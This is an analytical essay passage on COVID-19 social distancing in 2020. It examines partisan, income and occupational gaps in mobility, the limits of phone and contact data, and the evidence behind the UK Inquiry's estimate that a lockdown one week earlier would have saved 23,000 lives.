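It is less clear why people followed a request that carried no penalties. Watanabe and Yabu suggest that the request helped companies coordinate. A company may not want to send its staff home while its business partners keep their offices open, but a public request gives each company reason to expect that others will send theirs home too. Social pressure may also have contributed, since some Japanese people criticised those they saw out.

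A second study, also titled *Japan's voluntary lockdown*, divided the phone data by age. Official requests had less effect on older people than on younger ones, while information about the pandemic had more effect on older people at weekends and on holidays. The pattern was similar in Scandinavia, where Danish closures mainly changed young people's behaviour and older Swedes cut back without closures. In both places, government action had the largest effect on young people, who had the least reason to fear for their own health.

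## Who distanced and who did not: party, income and occupation

Visits to American businesses fell by 60 per cent, but the fall was uneven. Some people gave up nearly all their contacts in March and April 2020, while others kept many of theirs, either because they thought the danger was exaggerated or because they had to go to work. These reasons matter for judging official delay, because a government can warn people who are unwilling to stay at home, or forbid what they are doing, but people who can't afford to miss a shift need money.

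Allcott, Boxell and colleagues (2020), in *Polarization and public health*, built a simple model of why some people take more risks than others. Some may lose more by staying in, for example in wages. Others may live where there is less virus, or be young and healthy enough to have little to fear. These reasons can all be sensible from the person's own point of view, even if they ignore the risk of infecting others. But people may also go out because they underestimate the danger.

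### Republican and Democratic counties

Allcott and colleagues used the same company's phone data as Goolsbee and Syverson and sorted counties by Donald Trump's share of the 2016 vote. Visits followed the same trend in Republican and Democratic counties in February 2020 but began to diverge in March. In the week of 6 April, when visits were at their lowest, a county where Trump had won 81 per cent of the vote had 11.5 per cent more visits than a similar county where he had won 41 per cent. By the week of 11 May the gap had grown to 15.2 per cent.

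"Similar" means the estimates adjust for population density, local cases and deaths, stay-at-home orders, age, income, education, occupations and the weather, as well as anything that affected the whole state that week. These adjustments shrink the gap, since Democratic areas were denser and harder hit, but they don't remove it. The same method shows no gap in the same months of 2019. The gap also appeared at weekends, so differences in working from home can't fully explain it.

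The gap is small compared with the fall that all these counties shared. By the week of 6 April, visits were down 64 per cent from late January, leaving 36 of every 100. An extra 11.5 per cent of those 36 is about four visits, or 6.5 per cent of the 64 lost.

In early April Allcott and colleagues also surveyed 2,000 adults. The table compares the answers of strong Democrats and strong Republicans.

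| Survey answer, 4–7 April 2020 | Strong Democrats | Strong Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in contact with other people | 72.1% | 67.8% |
| Chance of catching the virus within a month without distancing | 60.5% | 49.6% |
| Predicted new American cases in April | 231,129 | 174,491 |

About half the participants could win up to $100 for accurately predicting cases. The incentive did not narrow the gap between the parties, which suggests that people believed their answers and weren't just expressing party loyalty.

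Strong Republicans kept 32.2 per cent of their contacts and strong Democrats 27.9 per cent, so the Republicans had about 15 per cent more contacts left. If infections rise in proportion to contacts and R is 0.9 in a group behaving like the Democrats, R would be 1.04 in a group behaving like the Republicans, and infections would slowly grow instead of shrinking. Real groups mix, and people do not remember their contacts this precisely, but small differences matter when R is close to 1.

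*Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes* found the partisan gap as early as 20–23 March, in a survey taken when many Americans were under no stay-at-home order. Fan, Orhun and Turjeman (2023), in *A tale of two pandemics*, found that the gap persisted until February 2021, even among people at higher risk of dying from the virus. Lower risk is therefore unlikely to be the only reason Republicans went out more.

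It is harder to establish how many infections the partisan gap in distancing caused. In the spring, Democratic counties had more cases and deaths even though their residents distanced more. Movement fell less in Republican counties between March and May 2020, and Gollwitzer and colleagues linked this difference to later infections. *Partisan differences in physical distancing are linked to health outcomes*, a Johns Hopkins review of their study, advises caution because partisanship and distancing are both difficult to measure.

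*Identifying the Socioeconomic, Demographic, and Political Determinants of Social Mobility* (Jalali, Tran and colleagues, 2022) grouped 1,089 counties by how movement changed during 2020. The groups with more movement had fewer Clinton voters, and their cases and deaths rose sharply in November and December. They also had more residents over 65 and fewer with a college education, so the rise may have had little to do with party. It also came too late to show much about the cost of delay in March.

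### What Fox News viewers heard

Early in the pandemic, several presenters on Fox News, the most popular conservative news channel, played down the danger of the virus. Viewers choose what they watch, so those who ignored the virus may have been sceptical before they heard the presenters.

In a ProMarket article, *The Persuasive Effect of Fox News* (2020), Simonov and colleagues explain how they tried to separate the effect of watching Fox News from the existing politics of its viewers. Cable companies had long ago given news channels their positions in the channel list, more or less by chance, and a channel in a favourable position gets some extra viewers who didn't seek it out for its politics. The published study, which has the same title, combined these positions with data from about 8 million phones. It found that a 10 per cent increase in Fox News viewing in a postal district reduced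 the share of people staying at home by 0.76 percentage points. The results for CNN and MSNBC, which supported lockdowns, were inconclusive.

Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues (2022), in *Opinions as Facts*, compared two Fox News programmes that had been unusually similar in content before the pandemic. Tucker Carlson warned about the virus from January, while Sean Hannity largely ignored it or played it down until early March. In a survey of 1,045 Fox viewers aged 55 or over, Hannity's viewers reported changing their behaviour four to five days later than other Fox viewers, and Carlson's viewers three to four days earlier.

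The two audiences therefore changed their behaviour about a week apart, the same length as the delay debated in Britain over the first lockdown. But the changes were much milder than a lockdown. In February they mostly washed their hands more often, kept their distance and avoided large events. Phone data would miss much of this, and Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that the programmes affected infections mainly by changing how much people stayed at home.

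They also compared counties, adjusting for how many people watched Fox News and how many had their televisions on at each hour of the evening. Counties where Hannity's audience was one standard deviation larger relative to Carlson's (a typical difference between places) had 2 per cent more COVID-19 deaths by 21 March and 9 per cent more by 11 April. A second analysis used differences in when people watch television, which should have little to do with what they think of either presenter, and also found more cases and deaths where more people watched Hannity. The county results make it more likely that the programmes themselves had an effect, whereas the survey results alone could reflect faulty memories or the kind of people each programme attracts.

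Allcott and colleagues note that Trump and other Republican officials sometimes played down the crisis, but they can't tell from their data how much of the partisan gap this caused. If such statements made people less careful, the government was partly to blame for their unwillingness to stay at home, as well as for the timing of its orders.

### Richer and poorer neighbourhoods

*Financial relief policy and social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that Americans in every income group distanced more after state emergency declarations, but the poorest fifth responded least and the richest fifth most. Weill and colleagues had reported the same pattern in 2020. One likely reason is that employers could respond to a declaration by sending office staff home, but not warehouse crews. Exemptions for certain jobs can't explain the difference, because the declarations weren't orders.

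Besley and Dray found no significant association between a county's median income and distancing when they looked at income alone. When they accounted for age, education, politics and other characteristics, an extra $13,884 of median household income was associated with 1.5 percentage points more distancing. A single county can contain both rich suburbs and crowded flats, so county averages hide much of the difference between income groups, and comparing neighbourhoods is more informative.

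Herrera-Diestra, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Community Risk, Mobility Patterns, and COVID-19 Hospitalization Risk in Texas*, compared 623 postal districts, or ZIP codes, in the 20 most populous counties of Texas. They ranked each district by social vulnerability, using 15 census measures, and calculated how far its residents had reduced their visits:

reduction index = (normal visits − actual visits) / (normal visits + actual visits)

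The index is 0 when visits are unchanged and 1 when they have stopped. It averaged 0.57 in the second week of April, which means visits were 73 per cent below normal.

In early March, vulnerable districts reduced their visits about as much as others. A gap then opened and was widest in late March, when districts at the 75th percentile of vulnerability had reduced movement by 12 to 13 points less than those at the 25th. These appear to be points on the index, which understate the difference in remaining visits. For example, a district scoring 0.57 keeps 27 per cent of its normal visits, while one scoring 0.445 keeps 38 per cent, or 40 per cent more.

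The Texas gap is much larger than the partisan gap of 11.5 per cent, although Allcott and colleagues adjusted for many more differences between places. It is also uncertain because poorer people are under-represented in phone data. Vulnerability explained only 13 per cent of the variation between districts on 2 April, so many poor neighbourhoods must have cut back as much as richer ones.

Herrera-Diestra and colleagues attribute the gap to constraints such as essential jobs, crowded housing and caring for relatives, rather than to ignorance of the danger or unwillingness to follow advice. They didn't measure attitudes, so this is an interpretation, but the kinds of places people visited support it. Residents of vulnerable districts kept going to hospitals, pharmacies and supermarkets, in some cases more than before the pandemic. Some of them probably worked there. The gap between Republican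 and Democratic counties was widest for hotels, restaurants, entertainment and shops, where more visits were optional.

The study also included 65,474 hospital admissions for COVID-19. Districts that had reduced their visits more had fewer admissions four weeks later, but this association was weaker in vulnerable districts. If the model used the vulnerability score on its original scale from 0 to 1, the association disappears at the top of the scale. One possible reason is that a person who gives up shopping trips but still works in a crowded kitchen has avoided only some of the risk of infection. Differences in access to hospitals could also have affected the figures, and Herrera-Diestra and colleagues don't claim that reduced movement alone prevented the admissions.

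### Jobs that people can't do at home

The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that 37 per cent of American jobs can be done entirely at home. The rest include jobs in construction, farming, shops and restaurants, many of them badly paid. People in these jobs could stop seeing friends, but they couldn't avoid customers and colleagues without risking their wages.

Suppose a cashier has 20 contacts a day, 15 of them at work. If she gives up every contact outside work, she still has three quarters of her contacts. However frightened she is, she cannot make the two-thirds cut needed to stop the epidemic from growing when R is 3.

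An average can hide this problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the 37 per cent of workers who can work at home cut their contacts by 90 per cent and the others cut theirs by 55 per cent. The average cut is 68 per cent, which would be enough to stop growth if everyone behaved alike. But if each group mixes mainly with its own members and R starts at 3 in both, R falls to 0.3 among those at home and only to 1.35 among the others. Infections in the second group would keep growing by about a third with each round of transmission, and would also spread to those workers' families and customers.

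### Whether orders narrowed the gaps

In principle, an order should narrow a gap in distancing caused by unwillingness, because it applies to people who see no reason to be careful. The Danish closures did roughly this for age, reducing spending most among the young. American stay-at-home orders seem to have widened the gap between parties, probably because people who doubted the danger also doubted the need for the order. Chen and colleagues found a weaker response among likely Trump voters, and Porcher and Renault (2020) found in *Social Distancing Beliefs and Human Mobility* that orders had less effect in states with larger Republican vote shares.

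Orders may also have widened the gap in distancing between rich and poor. In Texas the gap opened mostly during the statewide order, which Herrera-Diestra and colleagues date from 20 March, and had largely closed by late May, after the state began to reopen. The order exempted construction, so builders could keep working while many other people stayed home. But employers were also sending office staff home in those weeks, which could have widened the gap too. In Travis County, which includes Austin, the gap opened on 12 March, before the statewide order, so the order can't have been the only cause.

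*County-Level Social Distancing and Policy Impact in the United States* found that distancing was related to household income and population density even before a county's first distancing policy. Richer counties also tended to be denser, so it is difficult to separate the two relationships.

### Pay, workplace rules and the cost of delay

Allcott and colleagues asked participants how much money they would want to cut off all in-person contact outside their household for a month. The median answer was $1,500. Though hypothetical, this figure suggests that full isolation was expensive for ordinary people, and it would be more expensive for someone who stood to lose a month's wages.

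The first federal relief payments, of up to $1,200 per adult, arrived in mid-April, after visits to businesses had passed their lowest point. That was too late to help anyone stay at home in March, when infections were growing fastest. The payments also went to nearly everyone, whether or not they stayed at home. They might have helped a worker get through a fortnight without wages, but they didn't protect her job if she stayed away. Sick pay is more closely tied to whether someone with a cough goes to work, which is the decision that matters for infection. Herrera-Diestra and colleagues recommend paid sick leave, workplace protections and better access to testing, but their study didn't test whether these would have reduced infections in Texas.

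The hourly workers who served Microsoft's offices could stay at home without losing their income because Microsoft had promised to keep paying them. A cashier at a small grocer had no such guarantee, and even an earlier stay-at-home order would probably have let the shop stay open.

For someone who kept eating out because he thought the virus was harmless, the delay that mattered was in warning him or closing the restaurant. A cashier who caught the virus at work the week before a lockdown order may already have known the danger. If the order exempted her job, issuing it a week earlier would have helped her only by reducing infections among her customers and colleagues. Her infection may have had more to do with the government's delay in providing sick pay and setting rules for crowded workplaces. Estimates based only on the date of a lockdown leave out that delay.

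## What phone and card records say about infection

Phone and card records show quite accurately when people changed their behaviour in March 2020, and fairly well by how much, but they are much weaker evidence about infection. A recorded visit represents a risk of infection only if the visitor's phone is in the sample, the data company places it in the right building, and the visitor spends long enough near other people to catch the virus or pass it on. A share of lost visits can therefore be very different from a share of prevented infections or deaths.

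### Whose phones are in the sample

SafeGraph, whose data Goolsbee and Syverson used, gets its location data from apps whose users have agreed to share it, such as weather and navigation apps, but doesn't disclose which ones. In 2019, 96 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 29 owned a smartphone, compared with 53 per cent of those over 65.

Coston, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits*, tested which people the phone data missed. They needed places with reliable records of how many people came and who they were, so they chose polling stations in North Carolina at the 2018 general election. Voter files gave the age and race of nearly 540,000 people who voted in person at 558 of these stations. To exclude people who had come for other reasons, they subtracted the average phone count of the day before and the day after from the election-day count.

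SafeGraph's phone counts rose clearly on election day but did not reliably show how many people voted at any single polling place. Where the company recorded 20 extra phones, between about 300 and 2,300 people had voted, so it had captured between less than 1 per cent and 7 per cent of them. Coverage was lower where more voters were over 65 or non-white. A health department that distributed masks in proportion to the phone counts would have sent 37 per cent too few to places with older, less white voters and 33 per cent too many to places with younger, whiter voters.

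These results come from one state and describe places, not individuals. SafeGraph had checked its own sample and found it representative, but it assumed that phone owners resembled the average resident of their neighbourhood. Coston and colleagues' audit is more convincing because they had records of the actual voters.

Uneven coverage matters less when researchers compare visits to the same business over time, as Goolsbee and Syverson did, because the same customers are missing before and after. It still distorts the result if the missing people changed their behaviour more or less than others. Suppose a café has 50 older and 50 younger customers, and the phone sample includes one in 20 of the older and one in ten of the younger. If all the older customers stay away, the café loses half its customers, but the expected phone count falls by only a third, from 7.5 to 5. Undercounting older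 people may therefore make the fall in visits look too small, while undercounting poorer people, who often had to keep going out, may make it look too large.

Dates are more reliable, because a biased sample would put the start of the decline a week off only if the people in it had reacted a week earlier or later than everyone else.

### From a visit to a contact

Phone location data don't always show which building a person is in. SafeGraph warns that visits to a Starbucks in midtown Manhattan are harder to measure than visits to a stand-alone Starbucks in a suburb. Someone at home in a flat above a restaurant could likewise be counted as a diner.

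Phone records show little about the risk of infection, even when they place a visit correctly. According to *The use of mobile phone data to inform analysis of COVID-19 pandemic*, phone network records cannot distinguish contacts with a high risk of transmission from those with a low risk. *Analyzing the demographic, spatial, and temporal factors influencing social contact patterns* adds that mobile data don't show which age groups met, how long they spent together or what kind of contact they had. Ten minutes in a half-empty hardware shop and three hours in a packed bar may each count as one visit.

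Whether people met indoors seems to matter a great deal. In *Evaluating the effects of population mobility on transmission during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Trauer, Shipman and colleagues (2026) tested six of Google's categories of place against the course of the epidemic in each country. In many rich countries, changes in visits to parks explained almost none of the changes in transmission. Visits to shops and transport stations explained more.

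An overall fall in movement can also hide a rise in visits to places that stay busy. Wellenius, Vispute and colleagues (2020), in *Impacts of Social Distancing Policies on Mobility and COVID-19 Case Growth*, used data from Google users who had switched on location history. In the week after a state declared an emergency, people spent 9.9 per cent less time away from home, but visits to grocers and pharmacies rose by 8.2 per cent, probably because people were stocking up. Some of these shoppers may have met more strangers than usual that week.

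### What card payments miss

Card records measure spending, which is even less directly related to infection. A person who orders groceries online may spend as much as before while meeting only the courier. Card records also omit cash purchases, so card spending rises when customers switch from cash to cards, even if they buy no more than before. The Danish and Swedish study by Andersen and colleagues included cash withdrawals and online invoices, which makes it a better measure of total spending but not of contact.

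People can also make fewer but larger shopping trips. A household that replaces four £25 supermarket trips with one £100 trip spends the same but cuts its visits by three quarters. Much of the contact that spreads a virus, such as during a day at the office or an evening at a friend's flat, involves no payment.

### Britain's contact survey

A more direct way to measure contact is to ask people whom they met. *Quantifying the impact of physical distance measures on the transmission of COVID-19* (Jarvis, Van Zandvoort and colleagues, 2020) reports results from the CoMix survey, which began the day after the British prime minister announced the lockdown. From 24 to 27 March, 1,356 adults from an online panel listed everyone they had touched or exchanged at least a few words with in person the previous day.

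Respondents reported an average of 2.8 contacts a day, 74 per cent fewer than the 10.8 that adults had reported in POLYMOD, a survey carried out years before the pandemic. The share of contacts that took place at home rose from 34 to 58 per cent. On these figures, contacts at home fell from about 3.6 a day to 1.6, and contacts elsewhere fell from about seven to just over one.

To estimate R, Jarvis and colleagues tabulated contacts by the ages of the people who met. They used the table to calculate how fast infections would multiply from one round to the next if every contact were equally risky (the table's dominant eigenvalue). The result for late March was 0.24 times the pre-pandemic one. If R had started at 2.6, it would have fallen to 0.62, with a margin of error from 0.37 to 0.89. If it had started at 3, the top of the range Ferguson's team later estimated, it would have fallen to 0.72.

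The later course of the epidemic provides a rough check on the survey's estimate, because the survey used no data on British infections after the lockdown. Arnold and colleagues found that confirmed cases in England then fell by 4% a day. With six or seven days between one infection and the next, that corresponds to an R of nearly 0.8. This is somewhat higher than the survey suggests, as one would expect if the virus kept spreading in hospitals and care homes, which the survey did not cover.

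The size of the fall in contacts depends on the pre-pandemic survey used for comparison. *University students and staff able to maintain low daily contact numbers* cites averages of 10.5 contacts a day from a BBC project in 2018 and 26.8 from a University of Warwick survey in 2009. Measured against the Warwick survey, the fall would be 90 per cent instead of 74. Jarvis and colleagues may also have surveyed unusually careful people, and they surveyed too few people over 70. They surveyed no children, so they estimated children's contacts from the older data, leaving out contacts at school.

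An average also hides the people with the most contacts, who can infect the most others. According to *Disentangling the drivers of heterogeneity in SARS-CoV-2 transmission*, 13.7 per cent of people in Britain had more than 20 contacts a day before the pandemic, but only 0.4 per cent did during the first lockdown.

### What the survey says about the days before the lockdown

The CoMix survey ran every week for at least a year (Gimma, Munday and colleagues, 2022, *Changes in social contacts in England during the COVID-19 pandemic*), but it has no round from before the lockdown. The 74 per cent fall in contacts therefore combines the effects of fear, employers' decisions, official advice, closures and the lockdown order.

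The 178 people who took part in the survey on Tuesday 24 March were describing the 24 hours from 5 am on Monday, most of which came before the prime minister announced the lockdown that evening. They reported an average of 3.0 contacts, close to the 2.8 reported by those who answered on Wednesday, so most of the fall in contacts had probably happened before the order. But the sample is small, and pubs, restaurants and schools had already closed by that Monday, so not all of the earlier fall was voluntary.

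The survey also asked about the previous seven days, most of which came before the lockdown. Of 2,122 employed people in the participants' households, 54 per cent had not gone to their workplace at all that week. Of 271 participants who had planned to go to a restaurant, 118 found it closed or had the outing cancelled, 100 decided not to go and 28 went. Caution and closures each prevented many visits, even among people who had planned to go out. The answers don't show on which day contacts fell, or how many of the people who stayed away were following the advice of 16 March.

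### Movement and transmission

Studies from spring 2020 found that infections and movement fell together. *Association between mobility patterns and COVID-19 transmission in the USA* (Badr, Du and colleagues, 2020) compared phone-recorded trips with the growth of confirmed cases in 25 of the worst-hit American counties. Case growth changed about 11 days after movement did, roughly the time a person needs to develop symptoms, get tested and be counted. The correlation was above 0.7 in 20 of the 25 counties (1 would be a perfect match).

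Any two things that change sharply in the same few weeks tend to correlate like this. People travelled less in March, but they also washed their hands more, stopped shaking hands and avoided crowds. Members of the same team later extended the analysis to all affected counties and to mid-September, and found no consistent link after April. In their letter, reprinted by Technology Times (2020), they conclude that the early correlation was probably strong because people adopted many precautions at once. A separate analysis, summarised by One Health Trust (2020), also found that the link weakened after the first shutdowns.

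Nouvellet, Bhatia and colleagues (2021), in *Reduction in mobility and COVID-19 transmission*, found a similar change in most of the 52 countries they studied. They estimated R from deaths and tested how well Apple and Google's movement data explained it. In countries where the relationship changed, movement typically explained 74 per cent of the variation in R at first but only 30 per cent after governments relaxed their strictest rules. In Britain, it explained 98 per cent at first and 69 per cent afterwards.

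Movement in Britain at first had to fall by 43 per cent to bring R below 1, but later a fall of 18 per cent was enough. Other precautions had probably replaced some of the staying at home. A person who went back to the shops but kept two metres from everyone was still distancing, but phone data can't detect that.

The link between phone records and infection also depends on how movement is measured. *Novel mobility index tracks COVID-19 transmission following stay-at-home orders* (Her, Saeed and colleagues, 2022) covers four Midwestern states after their orders expired. The share of phones leaving home was not associated with later cases, but an index combining it with five other measures, such as time away and distance travelled, was.

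Bergman and Fishman (2023), in *Correlations of mobility and Covid-19 transmission in global data*, found a much weaker link between movement and transmission across 99 countries from March to December 2020. When movement fell by 10 percentage points, R was only 0.05 to 0.07 lower. At that rate, even a 60-point fall would lower R by at most about 0.4, far too little to bring it from 3 to below 1. But they adjusted for trends over time, which may have removed much of the fall that countries shared in March, and their average includes the summer, when the link was weaker.

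The recent study by Trauer and colleagues covers 122 countries, in most cases until 5 per cent of the population had been vaccinated. Movement data helped explain transmission in most of Western Europe and North America, but in 47 countries, including Russia and Indonesia, the model did best without them. One possible reason is that people in poorer countries could not give up the work and family contacts that spread the virus most. Another is that phone users there were less representative of the population. The North American result is compatible with the finding that the link between movement and transmission disappeared in American counties after April, because Trauer and colleagues used national data, which are less erratic, and included the first wave, when the link was strongest.

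They also found that transmission often fell by a larger proportion than movement did. *The effect of mobility reductions on infection growth is quadratic* reports the same pattern in many cases. This is probably because an infection outside the home requires two people to be out, so halving everyone's trips cuts meetings to about a quarter. The British threshold fits this well. A 43 per cent cut leaves 57 per cent of movement, and 0.57 squared is about a third, which is how much transmission can remain without infections growing if R starts at 3. The fit could be a coincidence, since other precautions also reduced transmission.

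The share of lost visits caused by government orders is not the share of deaths they prevented, partly because the effect of a given cut in visits depends on how much other distancing is already happening. If transmission follows the square of visits, the 7 per cent cut that Goolsbee and Syverson found would reduce it by nearly 14 per cent (0.93 squared is 0.865). With R at 1.1, that would bring it down to 0.95, and infections would fall. With R at 2.5, the same order would lower it only to about 2.2, and infections would continue to rise quickly.

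### Wet weekends

People stay at home more where an outbreak is worse, which makes it hard to estimate how many infections their caution prevents. *God is in the rain* (Shenoy, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by comparing counties in the same American state that had different amounts of rain on the last weekend before the state's lockdown. The comparison adjusts for temperature and for how wet each county usually is. Rain kept some people at home for reasons unrelated to the virus, so rainier counties began distancing slightly earlier by chance.

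Heavy rain reduced the share of people leaving home by 1.8 percentage points compared with a dry weekend. Shenoy and colleagues followed cases and deaths in 1,951 counties. Two weeks after the lockdown, each extra percentage point of residents who had gone out that weekend corresponded to 14 to 17 more cases and 1.4 to 1.7 more deaths per 100,000 people. The difference in cases was still growing after 18 days. A simple comparison that ignored the rain showed the opposite, with more infections where more people had stayed home.

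Most counties gained little from the rain, which helped mainly by lowering the chance of a large outbreak. An extra percentage point of people going out raised a county's chance of being among the worst-hit tenth by about 2 percentage points. This is plausible because a small minority of infected people cause most infections. Cancelling a party usually prevents no cases, but it may prevent hundreds if an infectious guest would have attended.

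The estimates look too large to reflect only the effect of people leaving home. The average county had 58 cases and two deaths per 100,000, so a single percentage point would account for a quarter of the average cases and about two thirds of the average deaths. The estimate for cases is also imprecise, with a range of roughly 5 to 24. Rain also reduced large indoor gatherings and long journeys, so the estimates probably include those effects. The result for deaths is particularly doubtful, because most people who caught the virus that weekend and died from it would have died more than two weeks after the lockdown.

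Mellon, in *Rain, rain, go away*, criticises studies that use weather this way, because weather affects so many things that researchers can rarely be sure which one produced the result. For example, rain might lead people who go out to choose bars over parks. Shenoy and colleagues checked this and found that indoor exposure fell overall. Their study is still the best evidence here that distancing a few days earlier, without an order, prevented infections, but it is too imprecise to show how many deaths a week's delay caused in a whole country.

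### Homes, hospitals and care homes

Someone whose phone stays at home all day appears to be distancing perfectly but can still catch the virus from another member of the household. In the CoMix survey, 24 per cent of household members lived in a home where somebody had a fever, aches, a cough or shortness of breath, though many of those with symptoms probably had other illnesses. *Social Distancing Associations with COVID-19 Infection and Mortality Are Modified by Crowding* found that American counties where phone records showed more distancing had fewer infections and deaths, but the benefit was smaller where more homes were crowded.

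Movement data don't capture infections inside hospitals, where patients can infect one another and the staff even when the streets outside are empty. Jarvis and colleagues warned that such infections could offset a decline in infections elsewhere. Because Britain was mostly testing people in hospital, they could also make case counts understate how fast the epidemic in the community was shrinking.

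Nursing-home residents rarely went shopping before the pandemic, so their shop visits could hardly fall. The staff who may infect them do travel, but the visit counts that Goolsbee and Syverson used exclude employees. Tran, Tran and Tran (2021) point out in *The Influence of Social Distancing on COVID-19 Mortality in US Counties* that most earlier American studies of distancing did not separate nursing-home deaths from the total. Some of the many early deaths in Swedish nursing homes may have depended on how soon staff could get tests and protective equipment, and a government's delay in providing them would not appear in counts of shop visits.

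## England: the claim that a lockdown one week earlier would have halved deaths

Phone records cannot show how many deaths a late order caused, so epidemiologists have estimated the number for England from deaths, hospital admissions and positive tests. According to the best-known estimate, about 23,000 fewer people (48 per cent) would have died in the first wave if the lockdown had begun on 16 March 2020 instead of 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry adopted this figure in November 2025. Three months later the statistics regulator reported that, in their calculation, the researchers had also moved the official advice to avoid unnecessary contact from 16 March to 9 March.

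### From Ferguson's evidence to the Inquiry's finding

The dispute began as the first wave was ending. On 7 June 2020 John Edmunds, who like Ferguson advised the government through SAGE, said that the delay had "cost a lot of lives". The health secretary, Matt Hancock, said that the government "took the right decisions at the right time". Arnold and colleagues quote both men. On 10 June Ferguson told a committee of MPs that acting a week earlier might have halved the number of deaths by then.

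In his witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson calls the claim that deaths would have halved deliberately conservative. Infections were doubling about every four days, so locking down about four days earlier would have halved the epidemic, and locking down a week earlier would have cut it by about 70 per cent.

In the statement, Ferguson also reports a 48 per cent reduction in deaths from his team's later modelling, in a scenario he describes as moving the lockdown from 23 March back to 16 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry used the figure in its report of 20 November 2025, and wrote in the executive summary that modelling "has established" it. The Inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, was more careful in a statement the Inquiry published the same day. She said that the failure to lock down earlier "may have cost lives" and that the evidence "suggests" a 48 per cent reduction.

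The Inquiry applies the 48 per cent to deaths up to 1 July 2020, but Ferguson applies it to deaths up to the end of November. The difference in dates hardly changes the headline figure, because his team's paper also has figures for 1 July, which give a 47 per cent reduction. But the 1 July result undermines his explanation of why the reduction isn't larger. He says that fewer infections in the spring would have left fewer people immune, so the autumn wave would have grown slightly faster, but that wave hadn't started by 1 July.

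The Inquiry's claim also covers only the first wave. The BBC notes that the report does not suggest an earlier lockdown would have reduced the total British death toll, which had reached 227,000 by 2023.

Hallett also found that earlier advice might have made the lockdown shorter or, "conceivably", unnecessary. At the very least, she said, ministers would have had time to see whether the restrictions were working. The Inquiry didn't quantify this effect. It also can't be added to the 23,000, because that figure is for a lockdown one week earlier, whereas here the government gives advice earlier and perhaps never locks down.

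### How the model produces 23,000

The figure comes from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (2021), by Knock, Whittles and colleagues, including Ferguson. They modelled England's seven National Health Service regions separately. Simulated people, divided by age, begin as susceptible, then catch the virus, become infectious, and recover or die. Care homes and hospitals have their own compartments.

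Nobody observed the rate at which people infected one another, so Knock and colleagues inferred it by finding the course of transmission that best reproduced the records of deaths, hospital admissions, occupied beds, positive tests and antibodies in donated blood. They estimate that R was 2.8 at the start of the epidemic and 0.68 in mid-April.

They also chose to model the transmission rate as a series of straight lines that join at the dates of key policy changes, so its slope can change only on those dates. Suppose that frightening news made people cut their contacts sharply halfway between two policy dates. The model would show a steady decline from one date to the next. It could still describe the overall fall fairly well, but it could not show whether the policy or the news had caused it.

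Knock and colleagues simulated an earlier lockdown by moving the policy dates, and the changes in transmission tied to them, one week earlier. In the simulation, deaths up to 1 July fell from 48,600 to 25,600 (interval 15,900 to 38,400), so the delay might have caused between about 10,000 and 33,000 deaths. This range assumes that the public would have changed its behaviour a week earlier if the policies had come a week earlier. If part of the change had other causes, the true figure could lie outside the range.

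In the simulations, locking down one week later than the real date raised deaths to 132,800. The date the lockdown ended mattered much less, because infections were multiplying quickly at the start but were few and falling by the end. Relaxing it two weeks sooner would have added about 9,400 deaths by 2 December, and relaxing it two weeks later would have prevented about 8,300.

The national lockdown also came at different stages of the epidemic in different regions. The epidemic in London and the South East began about two weeks earlier than elsewhere, so it was further advanced when the lockdown started. London had 96 deaths per 100,000 people in the first wave, compared with 86 in England as a whole, although Londoners are younger. Another week's delay would have raised deaths proportionally more in regions where the virus had arrived later, by 248 per cent in the North East and Yorkshire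 compared with 117 per cent in London, though these regional figures are very uncertain.

Care homes accounted for about 28 per cent of COVID-19 deaths by August. Knock and colleagues estimate that the residents' risk of infection kept rising after the lockdown began, peaking on 31 March in London and as late as 20 April in the East of England. Halving contact between residents and the general population would have made little difference, probably because the virus spread easily between staff and residents once it was inside. An earlier lockdown would have meant fewer infected people to bring the virus in, but the homes would still have needed their own precautions.

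### What moved a week earlier

In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, wrote to the Inquiry about the 23,000 figure. In the letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the regulator said that "established" and "would have been reduced" sound far too certain for the result of a model. It also said that the Inquiry had misdescribed the scenario. The regulator had asked Ferguson, who confirmed that the model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier.

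| | Advice to avoid unnecessary contact | Lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 16 March | 23 March |
| Inquiry's executive summary | 16 March | 16 March or just after |
| Model behind the 23,000 | 9 March | 16 March |
| Inquiry's finding on earlier advice | Before 16 March | Shorter, or none |

The misunderstanding is easy to excuse, because Ferguson's own witness statement mentions only the lockdown and the paper does not spell out that the advice was also moved a week earlier. The 23,000 is an estimate of the deaths that resulted from giving both the advice and the stay-at-home order a week late, not from the late order alone. The paper doesn't give separate figures for the two.

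In his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepts that "established" was too definitive and points out that the main report uses more cautious language. On the advice, however, he writes that Ferguson's confirmation "does not change the position", because Hallett relied on all the evidence she had heard when she concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier.

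That is a reasonable defence of her conclusion about the date. It doesn't support the estimate of deaths, because witnesses can agree that a lockdown was late without knowing how many people died as a result.

Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics and long-standing critics of lockdowns, object to more than the wording. In *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published* (2025), which appeared the day the report came out, they complained that the report did not adequately consider alternative explanations. They returned to the 23,000 figure in February 2026. Johnston (2026) sets out their arguments in a GB News article, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*.

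Critics object that the model depends on assumptions nobody can test, such as how fast the virus was spreading in early March and how people would have reacted to earlier restrictions. Hospital records show fairly well how fast the virus was spreading. But the critics are right about the public's reaction, because nobody knows how Britons would have responded on 9 March to the advice they received on 16 March.

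They also argue that the model combines earlier legal restrictions with earlier voluntary behaviour, and Ferguson's answer to the regulator supports them. This is a weaker defence of the government than it may appear, because the prime minister announced the voluntary measures in the model, on a date that he and his ministers chose.

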